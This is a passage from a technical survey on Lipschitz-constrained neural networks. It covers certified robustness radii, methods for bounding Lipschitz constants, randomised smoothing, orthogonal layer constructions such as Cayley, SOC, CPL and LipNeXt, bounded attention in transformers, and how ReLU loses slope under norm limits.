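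Random sampling hardly tests the region where most real inputs lie. With 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, a random point typically lies at an ℓ2 distance of at least 2.9 from any given training example. Sampling only the training examples, however, leaves out almost everything else. *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) finds that the choice of points determines where the property holds, and that earlier penalties made models monotone only in a small volume of the input space. It proposes mixing training examples with random points, which also places samples between them.

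Knowledge about regions without data can make a large difference when the data are ambiguous. Du and colleagues built a dataset on which the true formula, x³ + y², and an alternative, y + z³, agreed to within 0.05 at every training point. Penalizing the network for responding to input changes that should not matter greatly reduced its error over the full range of inputs. Their monotonicity penalties, however, made almost no difference on real data. Test accuracy on Adult was 84.98% with the penalty and 84.96% without it, apparently because the ordinary networks were already monotone almost everywhere.

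### When a penalty is enough

A penalty is enough when an occasional violation does little harm. A shop that ranks products by predicted demand may want the prediction to fall as price rises but can tolerate a few exceptions. The designer should still measure violations, as Gupta and colleagues did.

A penalty is also enough when a later check will prove the property for the finished weights, because the penalty then only has to make the proof likely to succeed. In the toy example, the squared penalty without a target leaves a slope of −0.05, which an exact check would reject, while the version with a target of 0.1 would pass. This only works if the network is small enough to check. Sartor and colleagues warn that the check can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

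A designer may also choose a penalty because a hard constraint reduces accuracy too much. The airline results give some support for this choice, with an AUC of 0.722 for the penalty and 0.708 for the lattice, but the lattice is only one type of hard constraint, and a more flexible one might perform as well as the penalty. The gain in accuracy also has to be worth the violations that remain. If a lender used a model like the one trained on Adult, some applicants could lower their scores by gaining a qualification, and higher average accuracy would not justify those decisions.

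## Turning a Lipschitz constant into a guaranteed radius

A robustness guarantee requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A penalty can make the network less steep, but it doesn't provide this bound by itself. Given the bound, one division converts a classifier's margin into a certified radius.

### From margin to radius

Suppose a classifier assigns a score to each class, and the function from the input to the full vector of scores is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2. At some input, the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin M. The certificate follows in three steps.

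1. If the input changes by δ, the list of scores moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most L‖δ‖.
2. For another class to draw level, the top score must fall by some amount a and the other must rise by some amount b, with a + b = M. The list then moves by at least √(a² + b²). This is smallest when a = b = M/2, where it equals M/√2.
3. The class therefore cannot change as long as L‖δ‖ is less than M/√2, which means that

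‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the certificate in this form. The √2 comes from the worst case, where the two scores move towards each other by equal amounts. With the ℓ∞ norm on both inputs and scores, each score can move by the full L‖δ‖, so the factor is 2 instead of √2.

For a network with L = 1, certifying the common CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of √2 × 36/255 ≈ 0.20, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of about 1.41.

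The toy classifier's certificates need no √2 because it compares a single score with a fixed threshold. Similarly, Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second version that bounds how much the difference between two scores can change. It replaces √2·L with the product of the Lipschitz constant of the network below the output layer and the distance between the two classes' rows of output weights. Perpendicular rows of length 1 are √2 apart, which gives the same factor as before, and rows closer together give a larger radius.

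### Multiplying the layer norms

The easiest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' spectral norms. In the toy network, the first layer has weights 2 and 1, so its norm is √5, and the output layer has weights 1 and −3, so its norm is √10. Their product is √50 ≈ 7.07, but the true constant is 2, so every radius computed from this bound is about 3.5 times smaller than the true constant would give.

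Among the five test inputs used earlier, only x = 4 had a certificate at radius 0.7. Its score of −1 is 2 below the threshold, which gives a certified radius of 1 with the true constant but only 0.28 with the product. Using the product would lower certified accuracy at radius 0.7 from 20% to zero, although the network is the same.

The product is too large because it is calculated as if each layer passed on exactly the change that the next layer amplifies most. The toy's output layer stretches a change by √10 only if one hidden unit rises while the other falls three times as far, which never happens because both units rise with x. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction of stretching and these directions are random. They found that each activation layer then inflates the product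 by a factor of about π. For a network with five linear layers, and so four activation layers, the product is about 100 times too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect on an ordinary convolutional network. The product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, which was itself only 1.13 times the steepest slope near individual images. Nearly all of the looseness therefore came from the multiplication. (The factor of 40 may be somewhat too high, because a search can miss the steepest point.)

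The product can be tight if the weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt*. This is one reason to build networks from layers with norm at most 1. For an existing network, the alternative is to look for a better bound.

### Better bounds for a finished network

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that, for three layers, approximating the constant within any factor is also NP-hard. The argument uses networks whose output is either zero everywhere or positive somewhere, where telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. If the output is zero everywhere, the constant is 0 and any estimate within a fixed factor of it must also be 0, so even a very rough estimate would distinguish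 the two cases. Unless P = NP, every fast method must therefore give a very loose bound on some networks.

Good bounds are still possible on many other networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, which the layer product does not use. If a unit's input changes by v, its output changes by some z between 0 and v, so z(v − z) is never negative.

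In the toy network, let x change by d, the left unit's output by p and the right unit's by q. The network's output then changes by p − 3q, and ReLU guarantees that p(2d − p) ≥ 0 and q(d − q) ≥ 0. Multiplying out confirms that

9d² − (p − 3q)² = 3·p(2d − p) + 18·q(d − q) + (3d − p − 3q)² + p².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most 3|d|, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 3. Finding the multipliers 3 and 18 is the difficult part, but a solver can do it automatically by solving a semidefinite program. This optimisation problem minimises the number in front of d² over all multipliers that leave only squares on the right. Fazlyab and colleagues call their program LipSDP.

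The bound is 3 instead of 2 because the inequalities include the weights but not the offsets. The slope would be −3 if the left unit were off and the right unit on, but the offsets rule out that combination.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with extra multipliers for pairs of units. A designer should avoid it because other researchers have found counterexamples to it, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*.

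LipSDP puts every layer into one matrix, which makes it computationally demanding for deep networks. ECLipsE, a newer family of methods, works through the layers in order and passes a small matrix from each to the next. Its memory use doesn't grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). The fastest versions replace the solver with explicit formulas for the multipliers. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) show that the layer product comes from one valid choice of multipliers, so the best semidefinite bound is never worse than the product.

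On the toy network, the existing formula ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 5.05, while one of Syed and Hu's new formulas gives 3.37 after tuning its one free parameter. The gains were smaller on larger networks. The best new bound was 3% to 8% lower than ECLipsE-Fast's on four networks trained on MNIST, and 9% lower on a random network with 100 layers. No formula was best on every network, but all give valid bounds, so a designer can compute several and keep the smallest.

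A method that runs on a large network may still give a useless bound. For example, ul Abdeen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet to 63% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of about 65,000. Certifying a radius of 1 with that bound would require a margin of more than 90,000. Their scalable method amounts to a layer product, and it checks each layer only in randomly chosen directions, so the bound holds only with high probability.

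### Bounds that hold near one input

A certificate for one input needs a bound only in the region around it, where many ReLU units may be unable to switch on or off. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) first choose a ball around the input. For each unit in the first layer, they compute its value at the centre and a limit on how far that value can move within the ball. A ReLU unit whose input stays positive has a slope of exactly 1, and one whose input stays negative has a slope of 0. Only the remaining units need the full slope range from 0 to 1. The narrower ranges give a tighter bound for the next layer, where they repeat these steps. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of layers.

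In the toy network, the ball of radius 2 around x = 4 runs from 2 to 6. Both units stay on across this interval, so the slope is −1 and the local Lipschitz constant is 1. The resulting certified radius is 2, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

| Bound on the toy network | Constant | Radius at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 7.07 | 0.28 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.05 | 0.40 |
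| Syed and Hu's formula, tuned | 3.37 | 0.59 |
| Semidefinite program | 3 | 0.67 |
| Exact global constant | 2 | 1 |
| Local constant from 2 to 6 | 1 | 2 |

A local Lipschitz constant doesn't improve the certificate at every point. At x = 1.25, any ball of radius above 0.25 includes points where the right-hand unit is off and the slope is 2, so the certificate remains 0.375, half the true distance of 0.75.

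A local certificate also can't exceed the radius of the ball, because the bound applies only inside it. A larger ball raises this limit but lets more units switch, which tends to increase the constant. It therefore makes sense to try several sizes. Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight, from 1/256 to 1/2, on an MNIST network trained with a penalty on its slopes. Their certified radii were on average 6.14 times those from the layer product. The gap was far larger on a random network with 30 layers, where the product was about 3 × 10¹⁰ and the local bound came close to the slope at the centre of the ball, 0.0015, as the ball shrank. But random networks can be almost flat in places, so the MNIST result is a better guide to what a designer can expect.

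Searching for the steepest slope near an input takes less computation, but it gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, and a certificate requires an upper bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses such a search to explain why networks often withstand larger changes than their certificates guarantee, and notes that the estimates can't be used for certification.

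### A large margin without a known constant

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger without moving any decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant also grows by a factor of 100, so the guaranteed radius stays the same. The size of a margin therefore doesn't indicate robustness until it is divided by a known Lipschitz constant.

Brau and colleagues compared the ResNet-56 mentioned earlier with a 1-Lipschitz network on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34 by the formula above. It was provably stable over more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 failed, even though its margin was one-thirtieth as large.

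The ResNet's margin fell at an average rate of 10.2/0.07 ≈ 146, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 146/√2 ≈ 103. A better estimate of the constant could not certify a radius beyond 0.07 on this image, because the network's answer changes at that distance. A tighter bound can only certify robustness that the network already has, so the designer has to change the training or the architecture to get more.

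### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a Lipschitz bound from noise instead of from the weights. It turns any base classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Averaging over noise blurs the base classifier's sudden jumps. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives a given class, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. As Brau and colleagues explain, Ψ⁻¹(p) is then 1/σ-Lipschitz in the input, whatever the base classifier is. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

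(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)).

The toy classifier outputs "A" between 0.5 and 2. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of x = 1.25 stays in that interval with probability 0.866, which gives a certified radius of 0.55, larger than the 0.375 from the Lipschitz constant of 2. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose output can differ from the original's. With σ = 2, the noise pushes 71% of the copies out of the interval, so the smoothed classifier wrongly outputs "B".

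Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a real network, so the method estimates them by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network assigns all of 100 copies to the same class. At 99.9% confidence, this shows only that the class has a probability of at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75. If the same happens with 10,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.60, so roughly doubling the radius takes 100 times as much computation. Up to one certificate in a thousand may still be wrong.

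Smoothing is a good option when a designer can't change the base classifier or see its weights, provided that the classifier is accurate on noisy inputs. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one evaluation per input, and its certificate holds with certainty, so it is the better choice when answers have to be fast or when even a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable.

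## Building layers that never amplify a change

A network is 1-Lipschitz if each of its layers is. With ReLU and most other activations, the designer only has to keep the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below 1.

A penalty such as the Parseval one leaves it to the optimiser to keep a layer's spectral norm at or below 1. Alternatively, the optimiser can adjust an unrestricted matrix θ while the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula that always produces a matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. Gradient descent differentiates through the formula, and no step can break the constraint. For an ordinary dense layer, the designer computes W once after training and stores it, so the layer then runs at normal speed, as Brau and colleagues point out. If the network needs a constant γ other than 1, it can multiply both its input and its output by √γ. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami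 (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do this for networks that steer machines such as quadrotors.

### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

The output of a network of 1-Lipschitz layers can change far less than the guarantee allows. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 1, but together they shrink every change to a tenth of its size. After ten such pairs, a change is 10¹⁰ times smaller, while the product bound is still 1. The network would then have tiny margins, and so tiny certified radii.

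Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every change in their input. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm is exactly 1 at any depth, and the product bound is exact for the linear layers.

The simplest formula, W = θ/‖θ‖, divides θ by its spectral norm, which the power method estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by θ and its transpose. The resulting matrices aren't orthogonal. Applying this scaling to both layers of the toy network, including the offsets, turns f into f/√50. The steepest slope falls from 2 to 0.28, although the guarantee allows slopes up to 1.

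Division also shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so 3 and 0.3 become 1 and 0.1. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) use a "spectral soft cap" that mainly lowers the large ones. It replaces each singular value σ with σ − ασ³ and then applies σ + ασ³ to the result, which hardly changes small values. They combine it with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, so they can choose α to cancel the largest increase that one update could cause. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 in a rescaled ℓ2 norm, compared with 7,618.8 for a conventionally trained network with the same accuracy, about 45%.

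### Formulas that produce orthogonal matrices

Two of the main formulas begin with the matrix A = θ − θᵀ. It is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Suppose θ has rows (1, 0.7) and (0.2, 3).

1. A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
2. I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the inverse of I + A has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
3. Their product W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

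The two columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so W is orthogonal. It rotates every input by about 53 degrees. Changing θ changes the angle of rotation but never stretches the input.

The second formula is the matrix exponential,

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. For the same A, it is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. A computer can only add up finitely many terms of the series. Stopping after the A² term gives a matrix that multiplies the size of every change by 1.0078, and stopping after the A⁴ term gives a factor of 0.9999. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), which applies this idea to image layers, uses five terms during training and twelve afterwards.

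Both formulas produce only rotations. Block reflectors (BRO) produce reflections instead:

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

If θ is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W reverses the direction (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular direction (2, −1) unchanged. θ must have fewer columns than rows, since any invertible square θ would give W = −I. Having fewer columns also keeps the matrix to be inverted small.

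Another method, LOT, uses θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ. It computes this with ten steps of an iteration other than Björck–Bowie.

### Rescaling and residual layers

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid inverses and iterations. They use W = θD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

Each column of θ thus gets its own scale, which is smaller if the column overlaps with others. If θ is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.3, both become 1 and W is orthogonal. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), its columns overlap, and W has singular values of 1 and 0.41. The bound holds in both cases, but in the second W shrinks changes in some directions.

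The convex potential layer (CPL) builds the activation into the layer:

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Wherever the activation pattern is fixed, the layer's Jacobian is I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖², where S is diagonal with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot amplify a change. For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 below zero and −1 above it.

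SLL replaces the single number ‖W‖² with a separate scale for each unit i, Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ·qⱼ/qᵢ, where the q are positive numbers learned in training. This combines CPL with the AOL rescaling and needs no power method. Hu and colleagues report that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training, even if they don't start that way.

The Sandwich layer places an activation σ between two matrices, which it constrains together. In the form that Wei and colleagues give, it computes

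√2·AᵀΨ σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Here A is an ordinary matrix, no longer skew-symmetric, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales that training can adjust. A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B. With one unit, A and B are numbers whose squares add up to 1, Ψ cancels, and the absolute slope is at most 2|AB| ≤ A² + B². The two matrices can have norms whose product is well above 1, because the constraint accounts for the activation between them.

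### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution computes each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels (values per pixel), a convolution can be written as a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix, which is far too large to orthogonalise directly.

Limiting a convolution kernel's length to 1, as if it were an ordinary list of weights, doesn't stop the layer from amplifying changes, because the neighbourhoods the kernel is applied to overlap. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8), which combines two adjacent pixels, has length 1, but if every pixel rises by 1, every output rises by 1.4.

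One way around the problem is to build kernels whose whole convolution has a known bound. BCOP assembles a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 small matrices, each orthogonalised by Björck–Bowie steps. AOL computes the overlaps in θᵀθ from the kernel's values without writing out the large matrix. SOC applies a skew-symmetric kernel several times and adds the results as in the exponential series. SOC never forms a single kernel to store, so it must still repeat the convolutions after training.

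The other way is to use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns. If the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, it acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channels by a small matrix of complex numbers. The layer is orthogonal if all these matrices preserve lengths, so the designer can apply the Cayley, LOT or BRO formula at each frequency. In the example, the kernel multiplies a uniform pattern by 1.4 and a pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels by a factor of magnitude 0.2. Dividing each frequency's multiplier by its magnitude would make the convolution preserve lengths.

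The corrected kernel would generally be as large as the image, so these layers keep it in the frequency representation. Even after training, each layer transforms its input, multiplies it by a separate matrix at each frequency, and transforms the result back. The work and memory needed to constrain these matrices grow with the number of pixels.

### Keeping the matrix orthogonal during optimisation

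LipNeXt, an architecture that Hu and colleagues published in 2026, trains an orthogonal matrix X directly, without a separate θ. X starts orthogonal, and a modified optimiser keeps it orthogonal after every update. A basic update has three steps.

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. Replace it with G − X·sym(XᵀG), where sym(B) = (B + Bᵀ)/2. This projection removes the part of the gradient that would take X away from the orthogonal matrices.
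3. Multiply the projected gradient by Xᵀ, which gives a skew-symmetric matrix S, and set X ← X·exp(−ηS), where η is the step size. The exponential is orthogonal, so the new X is too.

Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small step sizes, so the matrix in the exponent is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt measures the matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the size is below 0.05, it stops after the squared term; below 0.25, after the cubed term; and below 1, after the fourth power. For larger matrices, it computes the full exponential.

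The shortened series leaves a small error, which for a 2 × 2 matrix at the 0.05 threshold stretches lengths by about two parts in ten million per step. These errors build up over many steps, so at the end of each pass through the training data LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. The optimiser also periodically returns to an earlier X and applies half of the total update since then, which steadies training. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 73.2% with both measures, 72.3% without the re-orthogonalisation and 72.4% without the half-steps.

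Anyone implementing this should check that the exponent is skew-symmetric. LipNeXt uses a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can destroy the skew-symmetry. Hu and colleagues' equations take the skew-symmetric part, but their pseudo-code omits this step.

Brau and colleagues know of no such update that acts directly on a convolution kernel, so LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the kernel is small relative to the image, a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of them by one pixel, and mixes them back with Rᵀ. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation. A shift that wraps around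 at the edges only rearranges values, so it preserves length exactly.

The network shifts a sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Without shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the layers could no longer combine information from different pixels. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

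LipNeXt is fast enough to train much bigger networks. On the same hardware, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, a network of BRO layers with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, but BRONet's Fourier transforms need arithmetic on complex numbers, which common training software doesn't support at low precision.

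### Accuracy, speed and memory compared

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) is the fairest broad comparison of these layers, though it is now dated. It tests seven constructions in the same convolutional network at four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. Each network trained for up to 24 hours on one A100 GPU, so networks with slower layers made fewer passes through the data. The "2024" column below gives each construction's best certified accuracy across the four sizes on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255.

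The "Newer" column shows results for the same dataset and radius. Lai and colleagues published these results in 2025, and Hu and colleagues reproduce them. The networks had 59 to 83 million parameters and were trained on additional computer-generated images.

| Construction | 2024 | Newer | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the norm | – | – | Simplest to add to an existing network | Can leave the network much too flat |
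| Cayley | 61.1% | 77.7% | Exactly orthogonal | Slow training on large images |
| LOT | 64.6% | 76.4% | Strong results in small networks | Very high memory use |
| SOC | 66.3% | 78.2% | High accuracy in both comparisons | Several convolutions per layer, even after training |
| BCOP | 61.5% | – | No extra cost after training | Slow training |
| AOL | 61.5% | – | No extra cost after training, no inverses | Only nearly orthogonal |
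| CPL | 65.2% | – | High accuracy at low cost | Two convolutions per layer, sensitive to starting weights |
| SLL | 62.8% | 76.8% | CPL's structure without the power method | Two convolutions per layer |
| Sandwich | – | – | Accounts for the activation in the bound | Needs Fourier transforms for convolutions |
| BRO | – | 78.3% | Highest newer result, small inverses | Complex arithmetic for convolutions |
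| Orthogonal updates | – | – | Practical with billions of parameters | No direct method for convolution kernels |

In the 2024 comparison, CPL took only slightly longer to train than an ordinary convolution, while SOC took about three times as long. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL for general use, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the finished network has to be fast. CPL also did best on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 82.4% certified accuracy against 78.4% for SOC.

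They found that layers which add their input to their output, as CPL, SLL and SOC do, generally performed better than the rest. SOC and LOT were among the most accurate despite completing fewer training passes, so slow training was not a clear disadvantage.

The newer results weaken the case for choosing a layer by its accuracy. The gap between the best and worst constructions shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 1.9, and Cayley moved from last place to within 0.6 points of the top. The best score rose by 12 points, but this must come mostly from the extra data and other changes to the networks, because SOC alone gained almost as much. A designer can therefore choose mainly by how much compute a layer needs. AOL is a sensible first choice for a small network that has to run quickly, and the orthogonal updates of LipNeXt have the best record for very large networks.

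### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

None of these formulas is enough for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens, which stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. Its attention layers multiply the tokens by a weight matrix, then replace each token with a weighted average of the results. To compute the averaging weights, the layer takes dot products between tokens and applies softmax, which exponentiates each dot product and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials.

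Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An example with three one-dimensional tokens, −t, 0 and t, and all weight matrices equal to 1 illustrates their argument. The middle token's dot products are all zero, so it gives each token an attention weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If it moves slightly towards t, its attention also shifts towards the token at t, and the shift is faster when t is larger. The slope of its output at 0 is (2t² + 1)/3, which grows without bound as t increases. It is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

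The slope of dot-product attention is bounded if the token values are bounded, but the bound depends on their permitted range. Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between the transformed tokens. This "L2 attention" has a bound that holds however large the token values are, as long as the layer transforms both tokens in each pair with the same matrix. However, the ℓ2 bound grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N·log N.

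Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, is also an obstacle. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so it can amplify a change enormously when the entries are almost equal. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how LipsFormer, a design from 2023, replaces layer normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. LipsFormer also changes the attention and gives its residual connections adjustable weights. But as Newhouse and colleagues note, it doesn't constrain the weight matrices during training, so the bound can still grow.

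### Attempts to bound whole transformers

Newhouse and colleagues enforced a bound throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each step. They also divided the attention scores by the token dimension d instead of the usual √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz for inputs of norm at most 1, up to a fixed factor that they divide out. (They measure a change by its root-mean-square size in the token where it is largest.)

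A standard residual connection computes x + block(x), which can double a change even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, and this factor can compound across layers. An N-layer network can avoid this by using the weighted average (N − 1)/N·x + (1/N)·block(x), which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is.

A small transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of held-out tokens correctly. The results for a 145-million-parameter model on internet text were much less encouraging.

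| Transformer | Lipschitz bound | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, highly tuned | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also trained on four times as much text as the others. Its bound is finite but too large to be useful for certification, because once weight norms exceed 1, the tokens can grow from layer to layer, and the bound on attention grows with them. The true constant may be far smaller. The largest internal value that Newhouse and colleagues observed in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Such small values may have made training more stable, but observing them does not establish a bound.

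A more recent design applies the idea behind CPL to attention. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, compute

x − η·(weighted average of Ay),

where x is the token being updated, y runs over all the tokens in the context, A is a weight matrix, and the softmax weights depend on xᵀAy. The layer takes a step down the slope of a convex function, and the step cannot amplify a change in x if η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible value of ‖Ay‖². In the three-token example with A = 1, the largest permitted η is 2/t². If the context stays fixed while x moves away from 0, the slope is 1 − (2/t²)(2t²/3) = −1/3 for every t.

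Furuya and colleagues prove that deep networks of such layers are 1-Lipschitz in x for a fixed context. For changes to the context, they guarantee only that some finite Lipschitz constant exists, and it depends on the range of the tokens and the number of layers. Altering a photograph changes all its tokens at once, and therefore the context, so the design doesn't yet provide the kind of certificate that a 1-Lipschitz image classifier has.

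Image classification allows a direct comparison between networks with and without attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists results for CertViT, a transformer with L2 attention. On CIFAR-10, CertViT has a clean accuracy of 75.1% but a certified accuracy of only 33.1% at radius 36/255. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its certified accuracy is only 2.3%. The LipShiFT network keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts, much as LipNeXt does. Its certified accuracy was 65.2% on CIFAR-10 with generated training images and 28.1% on Tiny ImageNet without them. These two figures may be somewhat too high, because Menon and colleagues reduce the computed Lipschitz constant to compensate for dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, and justify this only empirically.

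A convolutional residual network of the same size reached 78.1% and 37.0% in their comparison, with generated images in both cases. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A designer should therefore use convolutions or shifts for a certified image classifier. Bounded attention is currently more useful for keeping training stable.

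## Activation functions and what a constrained network can represent

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every change in their input, but the activation functions between them may not. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, so small changes in that input have no effect. Later layers with a norm of at most 1 cannot amplify the changes that pass through the other units, so they cannot restore the lost slope.

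### How ReLU loses slope

The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz, with slope −1 below zero and 1 above it. A ReLU network with two hidden units computes it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the output layer has weights 1 and 1, so each has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 reduces both norms to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

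If a network has one hidden layer and each layer's norm is at most 1, no choice of weights can produce a V shape with slopes steeper than −½ and ½. A unit with input weight w and output weight a changes the network's slope by |a·w| at the point where it switches on or off, and the norm limits keep the sum of these changes to at most 1. A V shape with slopes −s and s needs a change of 2s, so s is at most ½.

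Extra layers can make the V steeper but never produce |x| exactly. Anil and colleagues proved that if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, a ReLU network must be linear. The gradient is a product with one factor per layer, and no factor can lengthen it, so it can only have length 1 if every layer preserves its length. ReLU does so only when every unit that affects the output is on, which makes the network linear. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) sharpened this result by showing that at most one of the network's linear pieces can have a slope of magnitude 1, while |x| has two such pieces.

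The loss matters for certification because the best possible score for a two-class problem is the signed distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that this distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, and that any flatter score gives certificates that are too small. A norm-limited ReLU network can represent this distance exactly only if the boundary is flat.

Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict in training. They trained networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, and the ReLU network reached only about 8. Under tighter limits, ReLU networks also kept more units active. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active for every training image, so those units acted linearly on the training images.

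### Activations that keep the slope

GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed as a replacement, splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is usually called MinMax and replaces a pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges coordinates, so it preserves the length of every change that is too small to alter the order.

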